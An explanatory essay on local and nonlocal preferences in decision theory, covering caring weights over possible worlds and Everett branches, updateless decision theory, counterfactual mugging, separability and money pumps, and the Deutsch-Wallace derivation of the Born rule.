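# Local and nonlocal preferences: how much an agent should care about other possible worlds, and what follows for its decisions

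## What makes a preference local or nonlocal?

In decision theory, a preference is local when only events in the agent's own world can satisfy or frustrate it. A nonlocal preference also depends on events in other worlds, such as other branches of a quantum universe or ways things might have gone but didn't. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in the LessWrong sequence *Geometric Rationality*, illustrates the contrast with a person who wants both to play video games and to save the world. The wish to play concerns this world. Garrabrant finds that the part of him that wants to play hardly cares what happens in other branches, and he doesn't think this is a mistake. The wish to save the world may extend to other worlds, because if many worlds exist and all of them are in danger, it is hard to see why saving this one should count for more than saving another.

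One way to model such a divided person is to treat each desire as a sub-agent with its own wants and bargaining power. A gamer and a rescuer, for example, might share one body and one free evening. Garrabrant has the two bargain over the person's time.

A local preference need not be selfish, and a nonlocal one need not be unselfish. A woman who wants her daughter to recover in this world, and has no view about daughters in other worlds, has an unselfish local preference, while a man who would like as many versions of himself as possible to be rich has a selfish nonlocal one. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the philosopher Huw Price (2008) argues more generally that decision theory is concerned with what the agent cares about at the moment of choice, and that her own future experiences are only one of the things she might care about. If she bets on a child's being happy next year, her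 bet reveals what the child's happiness is worth to her now, and the theory applies in the same way whether or not she will be alive to see it.

### Worlds and branches

A possible world is a complete way things could be, whether or not it exists. For example, one possible world matches ours until this morning, when a commuter misses the bus she actually caught, and it includes everything that follows. On the everyday view, only one world is real, and the rest are things that might have happened.

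The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, changes that picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains that when a quantum experiment has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own world, or Everett branch. If a physicist measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, one branch will contain a physicist reading "up" and another a physicist reading "down". In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003) stresses that this splitting needs no new physics. It is an approximate process that happens when a superposition (a combination of several states at once) spreads from the microscopic scale to the everyday one. Afterwards the branches, for practical purposes, no longer interfere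 with each other, so people in one can't observe or influence another.

Branches also have weights. Quantum mechanics attaches a number called an amplitude to each outcome, and the branch weight is the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose the weights are two thirds for "up" and one third for "down". In a textbook, two thirds would be the probability of "up", but if both outcomes are certain to occur, it is not obvious what that number measures. Greaves argues that it measures how much a rational agent should care about that branch. The idea of a degree of care is also useful well outside physics.

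### Caring weights

A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how good it is by the agent's lights: 10 for chocolate, perhaps, 5 for nothing to eat and 0 for olives. With several worlds in play, the agent also needs some way of combining the numbers. The simplest rule gives each world a caring weight, which is how much an outcome there counts for the agent relative to the same outcome in its own world. Total value is then

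V = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

where v₁ is the value of what happens in world 1, c₁ is the caring weight of world 1, and so on. Let world 1 be the agent's own, so that c₁ = 1.

A preference is purely local when the caring weights on all other worlds are zero, so the sum reduces to v₁. It is impartial when every world counts the same apart from its probability or branch weight, so c₂ is the branch weight of world 2 divided by that of world 1. Suppose rescuers save ten lives in the agent's own branch, which has weight two thirds, and thirty lives in another branch, which has weight one third. If each life is worth 1, the total is 10 under a purely local preference. Under an impartial preference, c₂ is one half and the total is 10 + 15 = 25. A preference can also fall between the two. For example, if the agent discounts other branches to a tenth of their impartial weight, c₂ is 0.05 and the total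 is 11.5.

The weights belong to a preference, so one person can have different weights for different things they want. In the same pair of branches, Garrabrant's gamer might have weights of 1 and 0 while his rescuer has weights of 1 and one half. Asking how much *a person* cares about other worlds can therefore be misleading, because there may be no single answer.

Probabilities and caring weights both multiply values, but they behave differently when the agent learns something. Greaves describes an observer, Alice, who has already split but has not yet looked at the dial, so she doesn't know which of the two branches is hers. If the branches have equal weight, she must count each at one half even if all her preferences are local, since either could be her own. Suppose she then looks and reads "up". The "down" branch now drops out of the sum for a local preference, because it was somebody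 else's branch all along. An impartial preference still gives it as much weight as the "up" branch, because which branch Alice is in doesn't affect how much an outcome matters on an impartial view.

### Two senses of "nonlocal"

People may mean two things when they say a preference reaches beyond a single world, and the formula captures only one of them. In one sense, outcomes in other worlds matter in their own right, as lives saved elsewhere do for the rescuer. In the other, what happens in other worlds changes the value of what happens in the agent's own world, as it does for someone who wants things to be fair between herself and her counterparts. Discussions often conflate the two, but an agent can have either kind of preference without the other, as two hypothetical examples show.

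The first agent wants a rescue in each of two worlds of equal weight and cares about both impartially. The entries give the total value to her.

| | No rescue there | Rescue there |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue here | 0 | 1 |
| Rescue here | 1 | 2 |

A rescue in the other world always adds 1, so outcomes there count in their own right. But a rescue in this world also adds 1 in either column, so its value does not depend on what happens in the other world.

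The second agent wants to win a prize, but she enjoys winning only half as much if her counterpart in the other world loses. If she loses, she doesn't care whether her counterpart wins.

| | Counterpart loses | Counterpart wins |
|---|---|---|
| She loses | 0 | 0 |
| She wins | 1 | 2 |

The top row shows that the counterpart's prize is worth nothing to her by itself. It matters only because it affects the value of her own prize, which is worth 1 in one column and 2 in the other. No choice of caring weights can reproduce this table. The top row requires the other world's weight to be zero, but that would make the two entries in the bottom row equal. An agent with these preferences needs a more general utility function, one that takes the outcomes in all the worlds together and returns a single number.

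Price gives an everyday example that involves both senses. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and none worse off, so any sum of the children's benefits with positive weights favours it. Price says many people would still think it the worse will because it is unjust. Such a parent cares about all seven children and also about how the money is distributed among them. Price thinks someone who believed in many worlds could reasonably take the same attitude to the people in her future branches.

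He contrasts "global" preferences with "in-branch" ones, and uses "global" for both senses. He draws the line there because even the rule "maximise the sum of in-branch values, weighted by branch weight" ranks entire universes. An agent who follows it therefore already has a global preference, and the question is whether some other ranking would be equally rational. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) discusses his point that preferences might attach to the overall branching structure of the universe, which would make no sense if there were only one history. For example, no single branch could satisfy someone who simply wants reality to be as varied as possible.

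Still, the two senses call for different arguments. Someone who denies that a stranger in another branch has any claim on us is disputing a caring weight. A person could accept that claim and still hold that a prize is worth the same however the counterpart fared. They would then be disputing whether an outcome's value can depend on what happens in another world.

### Which other worlds?

"Other worlds" is also ambiguous, and a case from Greaves helps clarify it. Before a spin measurement, someone who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, her successor in the "up" branch must eat olives and her successor in the "down" branch gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets anything.

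While she is deciding, the olive branch and the chocolate branch are both successor branches, meaning that they lie in her future. Greaves argues that she should care about each successor as one of her future selves, for the same reasons anyone has to care about a single future. Greaves relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is that later stages of a person are suitably connected to the present one. Both branches continue the world she is in now, so she doesn't need an unusually wide-ranging preference to care about them. An ordinary desire for a pleasant evening already extends to both.

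Suppose she signs, and consider the successor who is eating chocolate. The branch with the olives is no longer in this woman's future. It is now a collateral branch, one that has already split off from her own, and she can't affect it. If she cares about the olives there, she has a nonlocal preference in the full sense. If she doesn't, she may have exactly the same desire for a pleasant evening that she had before, now confined to her own branch. Price describes both possibilities for an agent's later selves. They may keep the "global" concern the agent had before the split, or each may come to care only about what happens in his own branch. He thinks neither possibility settles how the agent should choose before the split, since she has to act on what matters to her when she chooses.

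Finally, suppose that the many-worlds interpretation is false and the measurement has only one outcome. Then nobody ate the olives. The olive world is merely possible, and caring about it means caring about something that does not exist.

Many people think this last step goes too far, and Price gives the natural reason. He imagines that he has lost a leg to a shark and surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of the other, at a small risk of leaving him with no legs. If the operation succeeds, he need not care about the legless patient he might have been, because he has no duty of care to "a Man Who Never Was". In a many-worlds universe he could not say this, because the legless man would exist in a branch of low weight and his pain would be real. Price's general principle is that preferences can be about anything real, and he sets aside how that restriction would apply if possible worlds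 are themselves real in some sense. An argument for caring about other branches therefore does not by itself justify caring about worlds that never existed, although we can give either a weight in the formula.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

How an agent's preferences treat other worlds is a separate question from which worlds the agent still considers when it chooses. The second question requires two more terms. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it observes anything, such as one half for heads before it looks at a coin. A policy is a plan for what the agent does after each observation it might make, such as taking an umbrella if the sky is grey and leaving it at home if the sky is blue.

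An updateful agent drops the possibilities that its observations rule out, then picks the act that is best given what remains. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in a LessWrong post, the best agent is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility according to its prior (LessWrong, *Updateless Decision Theory*). Such an agent works out the best policy, checks what it has observed, and does what the policy prescribes for that observation, without revising the policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the theory is called updateless because the agent picks its policy before it updates on what it observes.

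An agent usually makes the same choice whether it picks a policy before observing or updates on the observation first. The expected utility of an umbrella policy is the probability of a grey sky times the policy's expected utility under a grey sky, plus the same product for a blue sky. If the result under each sky depends only on what the agent does under that sky, the agent can maximise each term separately, which is what an updateful agent does once it sees the sky. The two methods can recommend different actions when the result after one observation also depends on what the agent would have done after a different one. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* draws the boundary in much the same place.

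Such cases generally involve somebody who can predict the agent. In one that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a researcher who can foresee what a share-trading program will do has built a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if he is quite sure of being paid. An updateful program pays once the virus has been released, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Judged by the prior, however, the best policy is to refuse, because the researcher will foresee the refusal and not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a point in favour of choosing by policy. A defender of updateful choice can reply that a program that does face the virus loses at least $50 million more by refusing than by paying.

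An agent has to choose among whole policies, as a small game from LessWrong shows. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent considers only its present act and assigns probability q to its counterpart, who sees the other side of the coin, taking the $10. Taking $10 is then worth 10q on average and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent takes the $10 whenever q is above two thirds. Dai's first version of the theory could lead to this mistake. Under his revised version, the agent compares complete policies and follows "take $20 either way" because it pays the most.

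UDT does not specify what an agent wants, and it is compatible with entirely local preferences. But an updateless agent with a local preference scores a policy as if it had made no observations yet, when any world in its prior might turn out to be its own. It therefore multiplies the value of what would happen in each world by that world's probability and adds up the results. An impartial agent computes the same sum. An updateless agent may therefore accept a loss in the world it can see for the sake of worlds that its observations have ruled out, exactly as if it cared about them. In the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, for example, a stranger asks the loser of a coin toss to pay for a prize she would have received if she had won.

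## When does caring about other worlds change what an agent should do?

In many situations, caring about other worlds doesn't change what an agent should do. Suppose two lifeguards each see a swimmer in trouble. One cares about rescues in every Everett branch, and the other cares only about rescues in his own. As long as their actions affect only the branch they are in, and value adds up across branches, they rank their options the same way.

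The proof takes a few lines. Let a and b be two acts open to an agent in world 1. If the choice between them makes no difference to worlds 2 to n, the total value of a is

V(a) = v₁(a) + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

and V(b) is the same except that v₁(b) replaces v₁(a). Subtracting one from the other leaves

V(a) − V(b) = v₁(a) − v₁(b)

The caring weights have disappeared, so whichever act is better for the agent's own world is better overall. This holds even if the agent doesn't know what is happening in the other worlds, because it can replace each of their terms with an expected value that is the same for both acts.

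Rescuing one swimmer matters just as much to the decision when the agent also cares about a billion other worlds. The rescue is a smaller share of a larger total, but the choice depends on the difference between the options, which is still one life. The same is true for someone who adds several desires together. If a man values an evening of video games at 1 and a life at 100, the lives saved in other worlds add the same amount to his total whether he plays or helps, so they give him no reason to do more of either.

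The result covers only worlds that the choice doesn't affect. The woman deciding whether to sign the olive form affects both of her successor branches, so the weights she gives them matter even if all she wants is a pleasant evening. The proof also assumes that value adds up across worlds and that the agent has a single utility function, and any of these assumptions can fail.

### Choices linked by prediction

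*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an agent whose choice in one world makes a difference to another. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and must decide whether to pay.

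Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs the agent $100. Nesov points out that someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused, which would make paying cheaper than refusing, but his agent learns of the game too late to do this. The deal also happens only once, so the agent can't recover its $100 in a later round.

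Let c be the caring weight that an agent who has seen tails gives to the heads world, and count every dollar as equally valuable. Paying loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world, so it is worthwhile if 10,000c > 100, or c > 0.01. An agent with a purely local preference has c = 0 and refuses. An impartial agent has c = 1, because heads and tails were equally likely, and it pays. An agent that gives the heads world a tenth of that weight also pays.

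The 1 percent threshold is low only because the prize is a hundred times the payment. If Omega asked for $9,000 instead, the threshold would be 0.9, and an agent with c = 0.5 would refuse to pay, even though a policy of paying was worth $500 on average before the toss. Only an agent with c = 1 accepts every deal of this kind that looked good in advance and no others. An updateless agent with a local preference makes the same choices.

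Caring about the heads world changes what the agent should do only if the agent also treats its choice as making a difference to what Omega does there. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, should refuse. This holds even if the agent is impartial. It may want its counterpart to have the $10,000, but paying after tails doesn't cause money to arrive after heads, so the heads term is a constant and drops out as before.

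The wiki gives the same answer for evidential decision theory, in which an agent also considers what its act is evidence for. That seems right for an agent that no longer cares about the heads world. But if heads and tails both occurred, in different branches, and the agent cared about the heads branch, it would have a reason to pay, because paying would be strong evidence that Omega had predicted payment and that its counterpart had the prize. Nesov rules out this reading by supposing that the coin lands tails in almost every branch. Whether an agent should care at all about a heads world that hardly exists is a separate question.

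Some commenters on Nesov's post tried to make paying seem natural. One asked readers to imagine that Omega turns up and apologises, saying that it would have given them $10,000 but predicted that they would refuse to pay after tails. Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter replied that this isn't the situation in the puzzle, where the coin has already landed tails and they can't get the money.

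One commenter also tried an everyday version of the problem. A company has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000, and calls at a woman's house while she is out. Her neighbour Bob buys one for her with his own money, and it loses. Bob then asks for his $100 back, and the commenter asked whether this is a mugging or whether she should pay. One reader replied that she still owes him the money, and another agreed because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed out that she has a friendship to look after and might want Bob to do the same again. The story also doesn't make her winnings depend on whether she would have repaid a loss. So she can have good reasons to give Bob his $100 without caring about a world where the ticket won.

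Paying looks much worse when the stakes are higher. In one commenter's version, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with excellent outcomes if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to destroy the region it lives in. If each region counts equally, the threshold is c = 0.1, so an impartial agent should agree. One reply was that anyone who seems to face such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but as another commenter observed, it doesn't answer what a sane agent should do if the offer is real.

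Another objection is that the agent should also count worlds containing a rival being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, with prior probability q for No-mega and 1 − q for Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An updateful agent can ignore No-mega once it meets Omega, but an agent that cares about other worlds can't, because its policy also affects the worlds in which No-mega appears. Most people would give both beings about the same tiny probability, which makes q about one half and refusing the best policy. Defenders of paying reply that q should be close to zero, because Omega's existence is stipulated in the puzzle and No-mega isn't mentioned.

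### Keeping a secret

The link between worlds can come from an ordinary person who reasons well about another player, without any supernatural being. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show this with a card game in *Embedded Agency*. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

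They play once, and Alice's card is low. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so he will state 1 and she will lose a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob learns nothing, states 0.5 and costs her 25 cents each time. So before the deal, she would like to commit to hiding every card.

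Once Alice has seen the low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents in this world. It saves her 75 cents in the world where the card is high, because she loses 25 cents there instead of a dollar. So she should hide it if 0.75c is more than 0.25, which means her caring weight c for the other world must be above one third. Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The two do have the same structure, but hiding the card requires much more concern for the other world than paying Omega does. With a caring weight of 0.1, Alice would pay Omega but show Bob her low card.

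Governments do something similar when their spokespeople refuse to confirm or deny a story even though a denial would be true and harmless. If they denied every false story, people could infer that the stories they didn't deny were true. But a government has a purely local reason to do this, because it will face more questions next week. In a single round of the card game, Alice has no later rounds to protect, so if she cares only about her own world and has already seen her card, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing.

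Under UDT, Alice hides the card, since that is what she would have committed to beforehand. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and real agents think of possibilities they had not considered before. An agent that cares about other worlds has a similar difficulty, because it has to work out which of those worlds depend on its choice before it can weigh them.

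### When value doesn't add up across branches

Other worlds can also affect a choice because of how their outcomes combine. Suppose a rescuer has two plans, A and B, exactly one of which works. The same plan works in every branch, perhaps because success depends on an unknown fact of chemistry, and each plan is equally likely to be the one that works. She can pick a plan, or she can let a quantum coin decide, in which case her successors will use plan A in half of the branches by weight and plan B in the other half.

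If she picks a plan, either all of her successor branches are saved or none are, with equal probability. If she tosses the coin, exactly half are saved for certain. The table gives the expected value of each option for people with different preferences, on a scale where getting everything they want is worth 1.

| What the rescuer wants | Pick a plan | Toss the coin |
|---|---|---|
| A rescue in whichever branch she finds herself in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
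| As many rescued branches as possible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one rescued branch | 0.5 | 1 |
| A rescue in every branch | 0.5 | 0 |

The local rescuer in the top row doesn't mind which option she takes, because her own branch has an even chance of rescue either way. Caution doesn't change this, since neither option is safer for her. The impartial rescuer in the row below doesn't mind either. The method of choosing matters only to someone who values a set of branches differently from the sum of the branches' individual values.

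More generally, let f(s) be the value of saving a share s of the branches. Picking a plan is worth ½f(1) + ½f(0), and tossing the coin is worth f(½). The two are equal if f is a straight line. If each further branch saved adds less than the one before, tossing the coin is better. With f(s) = √s, for example, tossing the coin is worth about 0.71 and picking a plan is worth 0.5. If each further branch adds more than the one before, she should pick a plan. With f(s) = s², picking a plan is still worth 0.5, but tossing the coin is worth only 0.25.

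The same question arises when someone has to send two copies of an irreplaceable manuscript overseas. Each copy is as likely to arrive whether they travel on one ship or two, but using two ships makes it more likely that at least one arrives. The coin helps only because the rescuer doesn't know which plan works and the same plan works in every branch. If plan A worked in half the branches and plan B in the other half, choosing either plan would save half of them, and tossing the coin wouldn't help.

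Writers on many worlds disagree about whether such a preference makes sense. In the discussion of *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter claimed that no amount of splitting can increase the expected value of the future. Another replied that it can if value depends on how events are distributed across branches, and suggested the Mona Lisa as a possible example. Presumably, a universe with one Mona Lisa somewhere is much better than one with none, while further copies in other branches add little. A LessWrong question, *Are quantum indeterminacy and normal uncertainty…*, describes a related intuition that losing half of one's branches for certain feels different from running a risk that no version of oneself will exist anywhere.

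In Price's lottery example, someone who believes in many worlds might buy a ticket that nearly all of her successors will lose, accepting their small losses to make certain that one of them wins the jackpot. She might turn down the same ticket if she thought that only one outcome would be real, because it would then give her only a chance of winning.

The rescuer's coin affects many branches at once, but value that isn't additive across branches can matter even when an act affects only one. Suppose the rescuer can infer that her counterparts in all the other branches have already followed the rescue service's manual, which recommends plan A. Either plan has an even chance of saving her own branch. But if she wants at least one branch saved, she should use plan B, which raises the chance of that from one half to certainty. What happens in the other branches changes which plan is better, even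 though nobody is predicting her and her choice doesn't affect those branches.

The assumption of a single utility function can also fail. Garrabrant's gamer and rescuer bargain over how to spend their shared evening, and the result need not maximise a sum of their utilities. The proof then no longer applies, so the rescuer's concern for other worlds may affect the decision.

### Should what can no longer happen affect a choice?

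Paying Omega conflicts with a rule that many decision theorists take for granted, which Johan Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent might meet. The rule is that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. After tails, the agent can't reach the heads side. So if it would keep $100 in a world without any coin or predictor, the rule requires it to keep the $100 here.

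Whether an agent that pays violates separability depends on why it pays. Gustafsson counts everything an agent cares about as part of the outcome. Suppose that the heads branch is real and the agent cares about it. For this agent, the outcome of paying is that it loses $100 and its counterpart has $10,000. If it also regards Omega's prediction as depending on its choice, it can pay without violating separability, because the counterpart's money is part of what it is choosing. An updateless agent with a purely local preference also pays, but it has to reject separability, because after tails it chooses losing $100 over losing nothing on the basis of how things would have gone after heads.

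Rejecting it undermines some of the main arguments for maximising expected utility. Gustafsson defends expected utility with money pumps, series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. One of his examples is a person who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, the principle that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Here the third outcome is getting nothing.

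In his money pump for independence, applied to this case, the person holds a two-stage ticket. She has a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage, and passing gives her an even chance of $3 million. Overall this is a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she likes. An exploiter offers to swap the ticket for the same ticket minus a small fee. If she declines and then passes the first stage, he will offer her $1 million in place of the even chance. She can foresee that she would accept, so declining the swap gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket minus the fee. She therefore pays the fee, although she could have kept the ticket for free by declining both offers.

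The argument depends on her taking the $1 million once she has passed the first stage. She would if she looked only at what could still happen. But an agent that chooses a whole policy at the start can plan to decline both offers and then do so. It would turn down a sure million partly because of a first-stage failure that didn't occur, much as the updateless agent pays Omega because of a prize it can't receive. This creates a problem for UDT as people usually present it. An agent that follows UDT is supposed to maximise expected utility over policies, but it rejects the rule of looking only at what could still happen, which this argument for maximising expected utility relies on. A defender of UDT would need another argument for independence.

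The LessWrong question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the same point. The questioner asks why an agent that knows the whole decision tree shouldn't find the best ending, plan to reach it and stick to the plan. One reply is that the memoryless setting is just a toy problem for seeing whether an agent should rank outcomes at all. Another rejects separability outright, on the grounds that an agent chooses for its counterparts in other branches as well as for itself.

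Gustafsson's book defends the rule at length. He argues that an agent that sticks to a plan when it would prefer to deviate is irrational at the moment of choice, however sensible the plan was when the agent made it, because its preferences already include everything it cares about. If the agent comes to care about keeping to its plans for their own sake, he asks why it should, when the reasons for making the plan no longer apply. If the agent could instead make itself unable to deviate, that would be a further option and would belong in the decision tree from the start. Gustafsson's main idea, as he puts it in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that an agent should not be concerned now with what it could have chosen earlier.

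This is persuasive when what the agent has lost is a past opportunity. A missed chance to keep a ticket for free an hour ago, for example, is a sunk cost. The mugging is harder to describe this way, because the agent never had a chance to plan, and what Omega does after heads depends on how the agent responds to tails. A defender of separability can answer that the prize after heads belongs to a world that does not exist. But that answer relies on a view about which worlds deserve concern, which is not part of the rule itself.

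Following the rule can also leave an agent worse off in every world, including its own. Suppose that however the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer either way. Someone who regards the prize as already settled keeps the $100 but never receives the $10,000. Gustafsson could reply that this person has missed a gain but hasn't paid for anything they could have kept, and he treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. One reason for the distinction is that in some infinite series of offers, even an agent with flawless preferences has to forgo a sure gain. But the coin game has only two outcomes, and the agent could have done better in both by always paying.

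## Does many-worlds physics require equal concern for every branch?

Many of the philosophers who defend the many-worlds interpretation think a rational person should care about each successor branch in proportion to its weight, so a branch of weight two thirds counts for twice as much as a branch of weight one third. They deny that she should care about all Everett branches equally just because all are equally real. Their main argument grew out of a problem about probability.

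### Why probability is a problem

Textbooks use the Born rule, which treats an outcome's branch weight as its probability. Greaves separates two questions this raises for someone who believes in many worlds. The first is whether talk of probability makes sense when every outcome is certain to occur. The second is why, if it does, the probabilities should equal the branch weights.

The second question affects whether anyone has evidence for quantum mechanics. Suppose a laboratory measures the spins of 100 particles, and each measurement gives "up" a weight of two thirds. Physicists expect about 67 ups, and they count a result near 67 as support for the theory. If many worlds exist, every possible sequence of 100 results occurs somewhere. Only about 3 percent of the sequences contain 60 or more ups, but they carry more than 90 percent of the weight. If each sequence counted equally, an observer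 should expect about 50 ups, and the results laboratories actually get would be evidence against the theory. The philosopher Simon Saunders, in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), calls the effect of counting this way "mayhem". If neither weights nor counts determine what an observer should expect, the theory predicts only that everything possible happens somewhere, which no observation could confirm.

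Greaves proposes that a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights, and that this principle would answer both questions. She could choose by multiplying what each successor gets by its weight and adding up the results. The principle would also connect the theory to evidence, because how much she cares about each branch determines which bets she will accept before a measurement. If she then revised her opinion of the theory in a way that didn't fit those bets, someone could offer her a series of bets that lost money in every branch. Greaves presents the link to evidence as a conjecture, and she admits that her argument doesn't work against a person who never changes her opinion of the theory, whatever she observes.

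### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that the principle follows from the ordinary requirements of rational choice, and the philosopher David Wallace turned his argument into a formal proof. Decision theorists already knew that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. The conditions don't determine which set, so a person can be 99 percent confident that an ordinary coin will land heads without violating any of them. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), Wallace claims that an agent who believes in many worlds and knows the branch weights has no such freedom and must treat the weights as her probabilities.

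The proof uses ten axioms. Four of them describe which acts are available to the agent:

- Reward availability: she can give all her successors any of the rewards.
- Branching availability: she can split into branches with any weights she likes.
- Erasure: a successor can discard the record of a measurement and keep the reward.
- Problem continuity: if an act is available, so are acts that differ from it very slightly.

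The other six axioms restrict her preferences.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She can rank the available acts consistently, so if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c. |
| Diachronic consistency | If each of her successors will prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it too. |
| Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about physical differences too fine to affect any outcome she distinguishes. |
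| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind an extra split that leaves every successor's reward the same. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which they leave her branch. |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either doesn't alter this. |

The argument begins with a spin measurement whose two outcomes have equal weight. Act A gives the agent a prize if the result is "up", and act B gives her the same prize if it is "down". Wallace shows that she must be indifferent between them.

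1. After either act, each successor could discard the record of the result and keep whatever she has received (erasure).
2. The successors don't mind doing this, even if it splits them further, because it leaves their rewards unchanged (branching indifference).
3. Since no successor minds, the agent doesn't mind beforehand either (diachronic consistency).
4. Once the records are gone, both acts lead to the same physical state, with the prize in half the branches by weight and no prize in the other half. The agent is therefore indifferent between A with the records discarded and B with the records discarded (state supervenience).
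5. Each act is as good as the same act with the records discarded, so A is as good as B (ordering).

Someone who counts branches would accept this conclusion, because each act produces one winner and one loser. She disagrees with Wallace when the weights are unequal. Suppose act C gives a prize in a branch of weight two thirds and nothing in a branch of weight one third. Act D produces three branches of weight one third and gives the prize in two of them. After act C, the winner could make another measurement that splits her branch into two of weight one third. By branching indifference, the winner doesn't mind whether this split happens, so by diachronic consistency the original agent doesn't mind either. C followed by the split gives the same weights and prizes as D. The agent must therefore be indifferent between C and D, which means that one winning branch of weight two thirds is worth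 as much to her as two winning branches of weight one third each.

Comparing rewards of different sizes takes one more step. Suppose the agent thinks $400 in every branch is as good as $1,000 in branches of total weight 0.6 and $0 in the rest. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, then $400 has a utility of 0.6. Wallace uses this method to assign a utility to every reward, and proves that the agent always prefers the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from the branch weights.

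The woman who hates olives can use the result to decide whether to sign her form. Suppose getting chocolate is worth 10 to her, getting nothing is worth 5 and getting olives is worth 0, and the branch where she gets olives has weight two thirds. Signing is worth about 3.3 and not signing is worth 5, so she shouldn't sign. If she weighted the two branches equally, signing would also be worth 5 and she would be indifferent.

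Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that plans take time to carry out, so an agent constantly at odds with her successors could hardly act at all. He allows for occasional conflicts, such as when a person asks a friend to stop her from ordering a third glass of wine. But he thinks that people in a many-worlds universe split at least trillions of times a second, and nobody could cope with a conflict at every split. He applies the point to a joke rule from the philosopher David Albert, which says that an agent should care more about branches in which she is fatter, since there is more of her there. Someone who followed this rule would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to diet, but they would have no reason of their own to do either.

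He also defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Splitting happens all the time and nobody can control it, so nobody could act on a preference for more or fewer splits.

Critics have mostly disputed the axioms rather than the mathematics. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) checks the formal proof, finds some problems and suggests corrections. A second part with the same title (2018) argues that some of the formal axioms differ significantly from the informal versions that Wallace defends, and concludes that the theorem doesn't show that it is rational to follow the Born rule. It also raises a worry about circularity. To say that branches have separated, physicists must ignore the small interference that remains between them, and it is hard to justify ignoring something because its amplitude is small without already assuming that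 small amplitudes matter less.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *One World Versus Many* (2009), objects that Wallace applies a mathematically precise decision theory to vaguely defined branches. Kent also argues that even in a universe with sharply defined branches and weights, a coherent agent could violate some of Wallace's axioms, so they would not be requirements of rationality.

### The cost of treating weight as care

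Saunders and Wallace have suggested that someone about to make a quantum measurement should feel uncertain about what she will see, even if she knows that every outcome will occur. Greaves disagrees. In her example, Alice knows before a spin measurement that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves argues that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about, because there is no further fact about which successor will really be her. Greaves instead justifies applying decision theory by appealing to Alice's concern for both successors. The probabilities in the theory then measure how much Alice cares about each one. Some writers extend this idea from branches to all possible worlds.

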